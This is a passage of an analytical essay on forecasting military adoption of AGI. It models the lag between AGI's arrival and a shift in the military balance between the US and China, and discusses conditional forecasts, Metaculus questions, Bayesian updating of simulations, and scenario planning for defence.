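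The Cipher Brief goes further and argues that China can put its tech sector to work for the military tomorrow, while the United States must pass a bill first. That is hard to reconcile with the two million people who used the Pentagon's AI platform in a single week in 2026. A better point in the same article is that OpenAI's contract lets the armed forces use its models only through the cloud, and an enemy would try to cut that connection. An army with downloadable weights can run a model on its own computers, although Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need a data centre and could not run on a drone.

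Nobody seems to have estimated either country's lag in years. Until someone does, giving both the same distribution is a reasonable default, and a forecaster who thinks one side is faster should say by how much.

### What links the rivals' lags

Two rivals watch each other, steal from each other and prepare for the same war, so their lags are unlikely to be independent. Each of these behaviors narrows the gap, but by affecting a different term of the formula.

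*Imitation* lets the slower state copy what worked for the faster one. The Decoder reports that some Chinese plans mirror American ones, such as the Replicator Initiative for fielding large numbers of drones, and that progress on each side drives progress on the other. Copying shortens the longest gaps but doesn't bring the first shift forward, because one state has to adopt something before the other can copy it. Most states copied Prussia's breech-loading rifle within about four years of its victory over Austria, too late to help Austria in that war.

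*Espionage* mainly shortens D. A rival that steals the model's weights gets AGI almost as soon as the leader does. A weaker form is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger one's answers. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute described how Chinese actors create accounts and query American models on a large scale, according to AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up*. Beijing calls the accusations baseless, DW reports, and Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, credits Kimi's progress largely to talent and resources. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so if a company kept its AGI secret, D would grow unless a spy stole the weights.

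A common threat shortens both states' adoption lags. A Carnegie Endowment study argues that total war with a peer would reduce most barriers to military AI, but that some would remain because industry can't solve every problem quickly and integration at scale would still be complex. The two sides would also face different bottlenecks in a war. For example, the United States would need alternatives to Chinese sources to mass-produce autonomous drones.

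Two versions of the running example show that these links work differently. In the first, a common cause gives both states the same lag in half of all futures, and the lags are independent in the other half. In the second, the lags are independent, but the slower state can always copy the faster one within four years.

| | Independent lags | Same lag in half of futures | Copying within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
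| No gap | 30% | 65% | 30% |
| Gap of 10 years or more | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Median, at least one state done | 2032 | 2035 | 2032 |
| Median, both done | 2040 | 2039 | 2036 |

A common cause makes the first shift later, because when the two lags move together there is only one chance of a quick adoption. The variance of the gap between the lags is 2 × 66 × (1 − ρ), where 66 is the variance of each lag and ρ is their correlation. The standard deviation of the gap is 11.5 years with no correlation and 8.1 years with a correlation of 0.5.

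Some shocks affect both states but barely change the gap between them. A war over Taiwan would cut the supply of advanced chips, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites estimates of the disruption ranging from 20 months to perhaps 15 years. The part of that delay common to both countries shifts T but cancels out of the gap. Only the difference between their delays matters, and the essay leaves open which country would end up ahead.

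A link between the two states' adoption lags can also widen the gap between them. If the first state to finish uses its advantage to sabotage the other's computers, its short lag causes a long one for its rival.

### How large a lead would be decisive?

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series, makes the boldest claim about the gap between rivals. It argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying over 3,000. The series attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, and predicts that superintelligence will compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

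Those numbers are consistent, because at ten times the normal pace, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. A delay of 93 days would equal only two and a half years, far less than the gap between the two armies in 1991. For three months to equal 20 years, progress would have to run at 80 times the normal pace.

The essay does say that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI improves explosively. Its reason is that superhuman hacking, small drone swarms or new bioweapons might be enough before anyone deploys the system widely. In terms of the formula, the leader's lag has to be shorter than D, so that it finishes before the rival even has the AI. The running example gives this no chance when D is under two years, because its shortest lag is two years. The smooth mix allows shorter lags:

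| Delay D | Leader finishes before the rival has the AI | Rival finishes first anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | under 0.1% | 48% |
| 7 months | 2% | 46% |
| 14 months | 9% | 42% |
| 3 years | 32% | 33% |

These figures assume that the two states' lags are independent and have the same distribution. They would be an unfair test of the essay's claim if superintelligence could do most of the adoption work itself, because the mix of lags assumes that armed forces adopt AGI at a roughly familiar pace. But they show that if one state gets AGI only months after the other and both armies take years to adopt it, the race is nearly even, so the claim depends at least as much on the lag becoming much shorter as on a lead in AI.

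With a lead of one to three years, the leader depends less on adopting faster than its rival. If D is two years, equal lags are enough to put the leader two years ahead, and in the running example the chance of a gap that large is 65%. If D is three months, the leader must also adopt nearly two years faster to open the same gap, and the chance falls to 35%.

Weisiger argues instead that first-mover advantages are limited. He also cites Iraq, but the later war of 2003, as evidence that an unprepared military shouldn't fight a modern one conventionally. He thinks AGI would widen that kind of gap, but that the gain over an advanced military without AGI would be smaller, though real. The two sides therefore differ partly over whether China would resemble Iraq. China's army is already buying AI, so if it trailed by months, it wouldn't resemble Iraq unless the leader improved its weapons much faster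 than anyone has yet managed to build them.

Cyberattack is the best case for the leader, because software doesn't have to be manufactured and its lag could be close to zero. Weisiger grants that AGI might find weaknesses far better than people do, but doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless, since AGI would have no reliable way into systems kept off every network. AISI treats the months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. A rival that has already isolated its critical systems has less to fear from a short D than one that hasn't started.

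| Claim | Delay D | Lags | Gap it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months can be decisive | Months | Leader's lag shorter than D | Months |
| One to three years can be decisive | One to three years | Similar, or the leader's shorter | One to three years |
| A lead of months means little | Months | Years on both sides, and similar | Not reached |
| Rivals and nuclear weapons blunt any lead | Any | Any | None is enough against a nuclear power's core interests |

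No estimate of D or L can resolve the disagreement in the final row. Situational Awareness predicts that better sensors will find submarines, swarms of tiny drones will sabotage launchers and cheap interceptors will stop the remaining missiles. Weisiger answers that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them, that launching them is easier than stopping them, and that one successful strike could do intolerable damage. The leading state would need to be confident that no weapon would get through, and it couldn't test that beforehand. Weisiger's position is therefore stronger for gaps of a few years. It would weaken if the gap lasted long enough for the leading state to build and rehearse the defences, which is more likely if the rival's lag falls in the long tail.

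A gap measured in years also doesn't show how much progress happens in each year. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put that model about six months behind, a smaller gap than its predecessors had, but added that "the months are denser now". If progress keeps accelerating, the delay between two armies can shrink while the difference in what they can do grows.

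## How are such forecasts asked for, updated and checked?

The running example's numbers are invented, but the numbers in a real forecast have to come from people. How the question is asked determines whether their answers show a link between AGI's arrival date and the military adoption lag. Forecasters then have to update their answers as news comes in, and someone has to check those answers long before AGI or a military shift can show whether they were right.

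### One question split in two

A *conditional forecast* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. To forecast a shift by 2032, first ask how likely AGI is to arrive in each year, then how likely a shift by 2032 would be if it arrived in that year. In the running example only two arrival dates leave enough time. An AGI in 2027 leaves armed forces five years, and the chance of a lag that short is 70%. An AGI in 2030 leaves them two years, and the chance is 30%. The total is

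0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 37%.

An AI researcher can answer the first question and a procurement officer the second, so neither has to guess about the other's field.

The split also shows disagreements that are not visible in the total. Suppose a second forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and 20% in 2030, but puts the chance of a shift by 2032 at only 55% in the first case and 20% in the second. The total is again 37%. It would be 48% with the second forecaster's arrival dates and the running example's lags, and 28% with the running example's arrival dates and the second forecaster's lags. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this kind of exchange, in which you borrow another person's breakdown of a problem and fill in your own probabilities, because correcting a flawed model is much easier than building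 one.

Separate questions about T and L can't reveal a correlation between them. Suppose three forecasters all accept the running example's two tables, so each puts the overall chance of a lag of five years or less at 70%. The first thinks the arrival date and the lag are independent. The second believes in the race and drift worlds, and the third in the perfect negative ordering, where the earliest arrival has the longest lag. Their answers differ only when someone asks about the lag for each arrival date.

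| Chance of a lag of 5 years or less if AGI arrives in | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Race and drift worlds | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Perfect negative ordering | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The conditional answers, weighted by the chance of each arrival date, must average to the overall answer. Someone who gives a 2027 arrival a 40% chance, and who answers 70% overall and 80% for 2027, must average about 63% for the later dates. Many people will fail this check at first, so it is better to run it before using the numbers in a simulation.

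### What forecasters have answered so far

The largest public attempt is Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. Forecasters don't need a view on T to answer them, and they assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction unless otherwise specified.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will an AI company be a military power? (late 2025) | 6% | 59 |
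| Will nuclear deterrence no longer hold? (October 2025) | 30% | 34 |
| Will there have been a World War III? (late 2025) | 8% | 60 |
| Will humans be extinct? (2026) | 1% | 168 |
| For comparison, when will the first general AI system arrive? (2026) | November 2030 | about 1,900 |

About thirty times as many people forecast when AGI will arrive as forecast whether a company will become a military power. In January 2025, will_aldred's question about military power had 55 forecasters and a forecast of 10%, with a range of 5–26%. Ten months later, it had 59 forecasters and the forecast was 6%.

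*Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024) is the question closest to S. If AGI ended nuclear deterrence within five years, the military balance would certainly have changed. Anyone who accepts the 30%, and thinks AGI would be the cause, should therefore put the chance of a lag of five years or less at 30% or more. The illustrative mix of lags (49%) and the running example (70%) both meet this minimum. But 34 people is a weak basis for a minimum, and anyone persuaded by Weisiger's argument that hiding nuclear weapons is easier than finding them would put the figure much lower.

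On Metaculus, 357 forecasters estimated the time from a weak form of AGI to the first superintelligent AI, with a median of 28 months and a middle range of 8 to 117 months. A question about armed forces could ask for a lag in the same way. The main obstacle is probably writing a test for "changed the military balance" that different people would apply alike.

These forecasts also take years to check. The military-power question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036. If it defines AGI by the platform's own general AI question, the median arrival date of November 2030 puts "five years after AGI" at November 2035. There would then be nearly an even chance that the answer is still unknown on the scheduled date.

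The series announcement, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, advises readers to defer to the crowd on short-term geopolitics but to examine the reasoning behind some long-term forecasts before giving them much weight. Its author also put the chance of doom at around 60%, a level at which the no-extinction condition can matter a lot. A 6% forecast conditional on no extinction is 5.9% unconditionally for someone who gives extinction a 1% chance, but 2.4% for someone who gives it 60%.

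### Trees of questions

A question about 2032 is more useful with nearer-term questions attached to it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for such questions and arranged them as simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the answer to one question changes the odds on another. The case study involved 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled generalist forecasters. The "ultimate question" was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). Metaculus then published the four most informative nearer-term questions, and forecasters could answer the ultimate question twice for each, first assuming that the nearer event happens and then assuming that it doesn't.

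The same method could work for a military shift. The chance of a shift by 2032 is 69% in the race world and 13% in the drift world, or 41% on average. A nearer question might be whether, at least once before 2028, the Pentagon will have a new AI model on its classified networks within 30 days of the model's release. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of this is 80% in the race world and 30% in the drift world.

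If the indicator event happens, the weight of the race world rises from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15) = 73%, and the chance of a shift by 2032 rises to 54%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 25%. On average, the measure of uncertainty used earlier, p × (1 − p), drops from 0.242 to 0.222, or by 8%. Knowing for certain which world is real would cut it by 32%. So one decent indicator gives about a quarter of that reduction by the end of 2027.

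Forecasting questions provide no useful information if everyone expects them to resolve the same way, or if their odds are the same in every scenario, however important they sound.

### If it happens, and if someone makes it happen

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any particular action would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask how timelines would vary across investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

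This is good advice, but a conditional probability doesn't measure the effect of causing the condition. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from politics. Suppose forecasters in 2025 expect the economy to be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. They may expect this because a bad economy under a Republican president would both help the Democrats win and last into 2027. The forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't show that voting for Democrats harms the economy.

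The same problem arises with the race and drift worlds. If AGI arrives in 2027, the chance of a shift by 2032 is 80%, partly because such an early arrival raises the weight of the race world to 75%. But if a lucky discovery, unconnected with money or rivalry, brought AGI to 2027 whichever world is real, the date would not be evidence for either world. The two worlds would keep their equal weights, and the chance would be 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Someone who sees AGI arrive in 2027 should therefore use 80%, while someone deciding whether to bring it forward should use something nearer 70%, unless the means of doing so (a crash programme, say) would itself start a race.

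A question about the adoption lag has the same problem. If forecasters expect a short lag in futures where the Pentagon doubles its AI budget, the money may not be the cause. Governments tend to double budgets when they feel threatened, and a threat also speeds up training, approvals and contracts.

The remedy is to ask the question separately for each level of threat, then weight the answers by how likely each level was before the decision. People tire of this quickly because ten yes-or-no background variables produce 1,024 combinations. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI forecasters could work through them cheaply. At least one company is trying something similar, though no study shows how well it works. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but in a test about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional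 ones.

The Institute is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change only one thing and replay it many times. They can't do this with a real arms race, so a forecaster can adjust only for the variables someone thought to list.

### When AGI arrives, or doesn't

A conditional forecast made in advance also specifies how to update it. If AGI arrives in 2027, the forecaster keeps the first row of the running example's table of combinations and discards the rest. If 2027 ends without AGI, the forecaster discards that row and divides the other arrival probabilities by 0.6 so that they add up to 100%, which gives 50% for 2030, 33% for 2035 and 17% for 2045.

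| | Before any news | AGI arrives in 2027 | No AGI in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 2032 | 37% | 70% | 15% |
| Shift by 2035 | 49% | 70% | 35% |
| Median shift date | 2037 | 2032 | 2040 |
| Mean shift date | 2039.3 | 2035 | 2042.2 |
| Shift after 2050 | 12% | 10% | 13% |

If AGI arrives in 2027, the median date of the shift moves five years earlier, and if it doesn't, the median moves three years later. The chance of a very late shift hardly changes in either case, because it comes mostly from the 30-year lag, and the arrival date doesn't affect the probability of that lag when T and L are independent.

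The probabilities before the news are the averages of those after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. For a shift by 2035, this gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 35% = 49%. If forecasters expect next year's news to raise their probability on average, they should raise it now. The same is true of the means, but not of the medians.

If T and L are linked, the arrival date also changes the forecast of the lag. In the race and drift version, if 2027 passes without AGI, the race world's weight falls from 50% to 33%, and the chance of a lag of five years or less falls from 70% to 63%. A late arrival then delays the shift directly and also makes a longer lag more likely.

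### When nothing happens for years

In the running example, the expected wait for a shift can grow as years pass without one. When AGI arrives, the expected wait is 8 years. If AGI arrives in 2027 and no shift has come by the end of 2032, the lags of 2 and 5 years are ruled out. The 12-year lag is still twice as likely as the 30-year lag, so the expected total lag is ⅔ × 12 + ⅓ × 30 = 18 years, of which 13 remain. After 12 years without a shift, only the 30-year lag would be left, and the expected wait would be 18 years.

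The size of this effect depends on the tail of the lag distribution. The next table shows the median remaining wait for a force that has already waited some time, using the three smooth curves with a median of 5 years.

| Years waited so far | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 5 years | 4.8 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 6.0 years | 10 years |
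| 20 | 5 years | 8.3 years | 20 years |

Under this power law, a force that has waited 20 years has even odds of waiting at least another 20, whereas under an exponential curve the wait so far doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last.

Years that pass without a shift are also evidence about what the shift requires. In the illustrative mix of lags, the software-like case starts with a weight of 40%, but only 10% of its lags exceed five years. The major-programme case starts at 25%, and 98% of its lags exceed five years. After five years without a shift, the weight falls to 8% for the software-like case and rises to 48% for the major-programme case. A planner who had expected the shift to come from better planning software would then have good reason to consider major programmes such as shipbuilding.

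The chance that adoption never happens also grows. If a forecaster gave it 5% at the start and used the running example's lags for the rest, five years without adoption raise it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 15%.

All of this assumes that the only new information is that no shift has happened yet. But analysts would also see whether units were training with the new systems and rewriting their tactics. The table implies 13 more years from 2032, which would be too long for a force visibly halfway through that work.

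### Filtering simulated futures

A forecaster can update a Monte Carlo simulation by discarding the simulated futures that don't match what has happened. In the running example, about 4,000 of the 10,000 simulated futures have AGI in 2027. If AGI does arrive that year, the forecaster deletes the other 6,000 or so and reads the new median, 2032, from those that remain. This requires no new formula, so the method is useful for models too complicated to solve by hand.

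The AI Futures Project used this method to get its median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues kept their old model and its parameter ranges, and selected the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up they had derived from METR's estimate for November 2026. They then also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, which made the date later because futures that match both figures tend to have slower growth than those that match only the November one.

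The second filter is a useful warning, because one data point shows a level but gives little information about the rate of change. A single report of how many soldiers use an AI system would therefore be a poor basis for filtering adoption lags, while two reports a year apart would be much better.

The filter's evidence can also be wrong. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), proposed a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration in November 2026. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained at scale to reason, while Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If Anthropic simply got the same one-off gain later, AI coding agents may have had little to do with it, and the filter would have selected the wrong futures. METR's range was also wide, so the evidence doesn't justify a strict cut at 1.7. A gentler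 method keeps every future and weights it by how probable the evidence would be in that future, just as the race and drift worlds were weighted by 80% and 30%.

Updating on unlikely evidence makes estimates less precise because few simulated futures match it. If the evidence had a 4% chance in the model, about 400 of 10,000 futures would remain, and the standard error of an estimate near 50% would rise from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. Running 250,000 futures would leave about 10,000 and bring the standard error back to 0.5 points.

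Under the group's old settings, the November speed-up had less than a 4% chance. An event that unlikely can happen even if the model is right, but it should lower confidence in the model, and more computing can't change that. Suppose you had been 90% confident in a model that gave the speed-up a 4% chance, and had put the other 10% on a rival that gave it a 40% chance. After the event, the model's weight is 0.9 × 4% = 3.6 percentage points and the rival's is 0.1 × 40% = 4, so your confidence in the model should fall from 90% to 47%. Filtering skips this step because it assumes that the true future was among the simulated ones.

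Lifland and colleagues know this. They looked in their model's parameters and structure for reasons it had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. They also compared the filtered result with several simple extrapolations that don't depend on the full model.

A filter can't repair a wrong structure. In the independent version of the running example, the futures with AGI in 2027 have the same distribution of lags as the rest, so the chance of a lag of five years or less stays at 70%. In the race and drift version, the same evidence raises it to 80%. If the race and drift worlds are real but the simulation treats T and L as independent, evidence about arrival will never change its forecast of the lag. And if AGI arrived in 2027 and no shift had come by 2058, the filter would return no futures, because the longest lag in the table is 30 years.

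A military forecast is at least as likely to have a wrong structure as a wrong parameter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, notes that experts on catastrophic AI risks disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. Sarma and colleagues recommend building competing models with different structural assumptions, having outsiders replicate them, and asking red teams to construct futures in which a model's predictions fail. For S, a red team might start with a future in which AI short of AGI brings about the shift first, or one in which a government refuses to field the system.

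### Testing a forecast that nobody can score yet

AGI will arrive once at most, so no forecaster has a track record on it. Forecasts of a military shift are even harder to check, because analysts may still dispute its date afterwards. Forecasters can still test the individual parts of a forecast and the habits of the people who made it.

**Intermediate milestones.** Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. The AI Futures Project has tried something similar with its *AI 2027* scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to around 75%. For instance, the scenario predicted that the best score on a coding benchmark would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

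At 65% of the pace, the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. Yet in November the same group calculated that AI's own contribution to progress, which had been behind schedule in February, was five months ahead of the scenario. The early grade was fair, but it was a poor guide to a quantity that can accelerate. The 65% also depended on averaging over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%.

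Milestones do help to show whether a forecaster tends to expect AI progress too late or too early. Superforecasters said in the summer of 2026 that AI had a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and Alexander lists this among their failures. Company leaders expected progress slightly too early, and Todd reckons that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well. Establishing such a bias takes a fair number of resolved questions. If events that someone gives a 70% chance happen 55% of the time, about 40 of them are enough to make the gap clear.

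All those milestones concern T. Forecasters could do the same for L by predicting, before each major model release, how many days it will take to reach GenAI.mil, when it will run on classified networks, and whether a named command will change a written procedure because of it. These forecasts would resolve within a year or two, but they would test only the early steps of adoption, so good scores would leave the long tail of L untested.

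A forecaster can back-test a method by using only the adoption records that existed in 1900 or 1950 to forecast the lags of the next weapons, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. Hariri and Wingender's arms technology data would allow this. Their draft has 1,064 pairs of a state and a technology but only 29 technologies, and states facing the same weapon aren't independent tests, so the useful sample is closer to 29. Suppose each forecast gives a range meant to contain the typical lag 90% of the time. About three of the 29 technologies should fall outside their ranges. If the ranges were right, seven or more misses would happen only about 2% of the time, so that many misses would be strong evidence that the ranges were too narrow.

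No such test of military lags seems to exist. Such a test would somewhat overstate the forecaster's accuracy, because the records include only weapons that succeeded and anyone building the model today already knows how the tank and the jet fighter turned out.

**Sensitivity tests** change an assumption to see whether the answer changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested METR's estimates of the length of task that AI can complete. METR measures that length by the time humans need for the task, and treats the human times as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty in various ways changed the rate at which the task length doubles by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the lengths themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

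This is reassuring for a forecast of T. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, and Sarma and colleagues give a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019, so the error would move the date at which AI reaches any given task length by about eight months. That would matter a good deal for a forecast of 2027 but very little when the lag being added is 5 or 12 years. However, METR's stronger human testers may have taken the harder tasks, a bias that the author couldn't test and that could change the doubling time.

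A sensitivity test can reveal a fragile assumption only if someone thinks to vary it. It also can't show that a forecast is right, since a model can produce the same wrong answer under every setting.

Forecasts can also affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry planned around. A forecast of military lag might instead prove wrong because people acted on it. If a credible study put L at 15 years and alarmed a general staff into preparing, the lag might turn out to be 8 years. The study would then score badly on accuracy even though it had been useful.

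### Scenarios or probabilities?

Because little about AGI forecasts can be tested, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use them to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to cope with, especially those that nobody has prepared for. Planning for harder cases often produces tools that also work in easier ones, and it guards against the habit of planning for the most comfortable future.

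Arguing about whether the chance of a shift by 2029 is 8% or 12% wastes a staff's time if the same preparations make sense at both figures. Scenarios include details that a probability leaves out, such as which company has the AGI and whether that company is in a legal dispute with the government.

But planners who choose between scenarios still weigh their likelihood, since calling a scenario "plausible" is a judgement of probability without a number. An invasion by a close ally would be consequential, hard to cope with and unprepared for, but few staffs would spend much on it because it is so unlikely. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe the danger of giving short timelines too much weight. Money spent on speculative cases isn't available for present problems, and the argument that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing can justify almost any expense if nobody asks how likely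 the disaster is.

Their answer is to favour investments that pay off in every scenario, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Those should come first, but the rest of a defence budget goes to things that pay off only in some futures. A submarine class due in 2040 makes most sense if the shift comes late, while an emergency programme to connect classified networks makes most sense if it comes early. A staff that can't afford both has to judge which future is more likely, even if it doesn't write down a probability.

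RAND's wargames in 2024 suggest that officials privately supply their own odds on the lead time even when a scenario gives none. Sarma and colleagues report that participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and with how much lead time they believed they had.

The probability only has to be precise enough to show which side of a threshold it falls on. If a preparation costs 1 unit and avoids a loss of 20 units should the shift come by 2029, it is worth buying when the chance of that exceeds 5%. The running example gives 12% and the Metaculus curve with the illustrative mix of lags gives 8%. Both are above the threshold, so the difference between them doesn't affect the decision. With perfect negative ordering, both would give zero and the preparation would be a waste. The more useful question is therefore whether an early AGI would meet unprepared armed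 forces, and a scenario can help the staff think that through before anyone estimates a probability.
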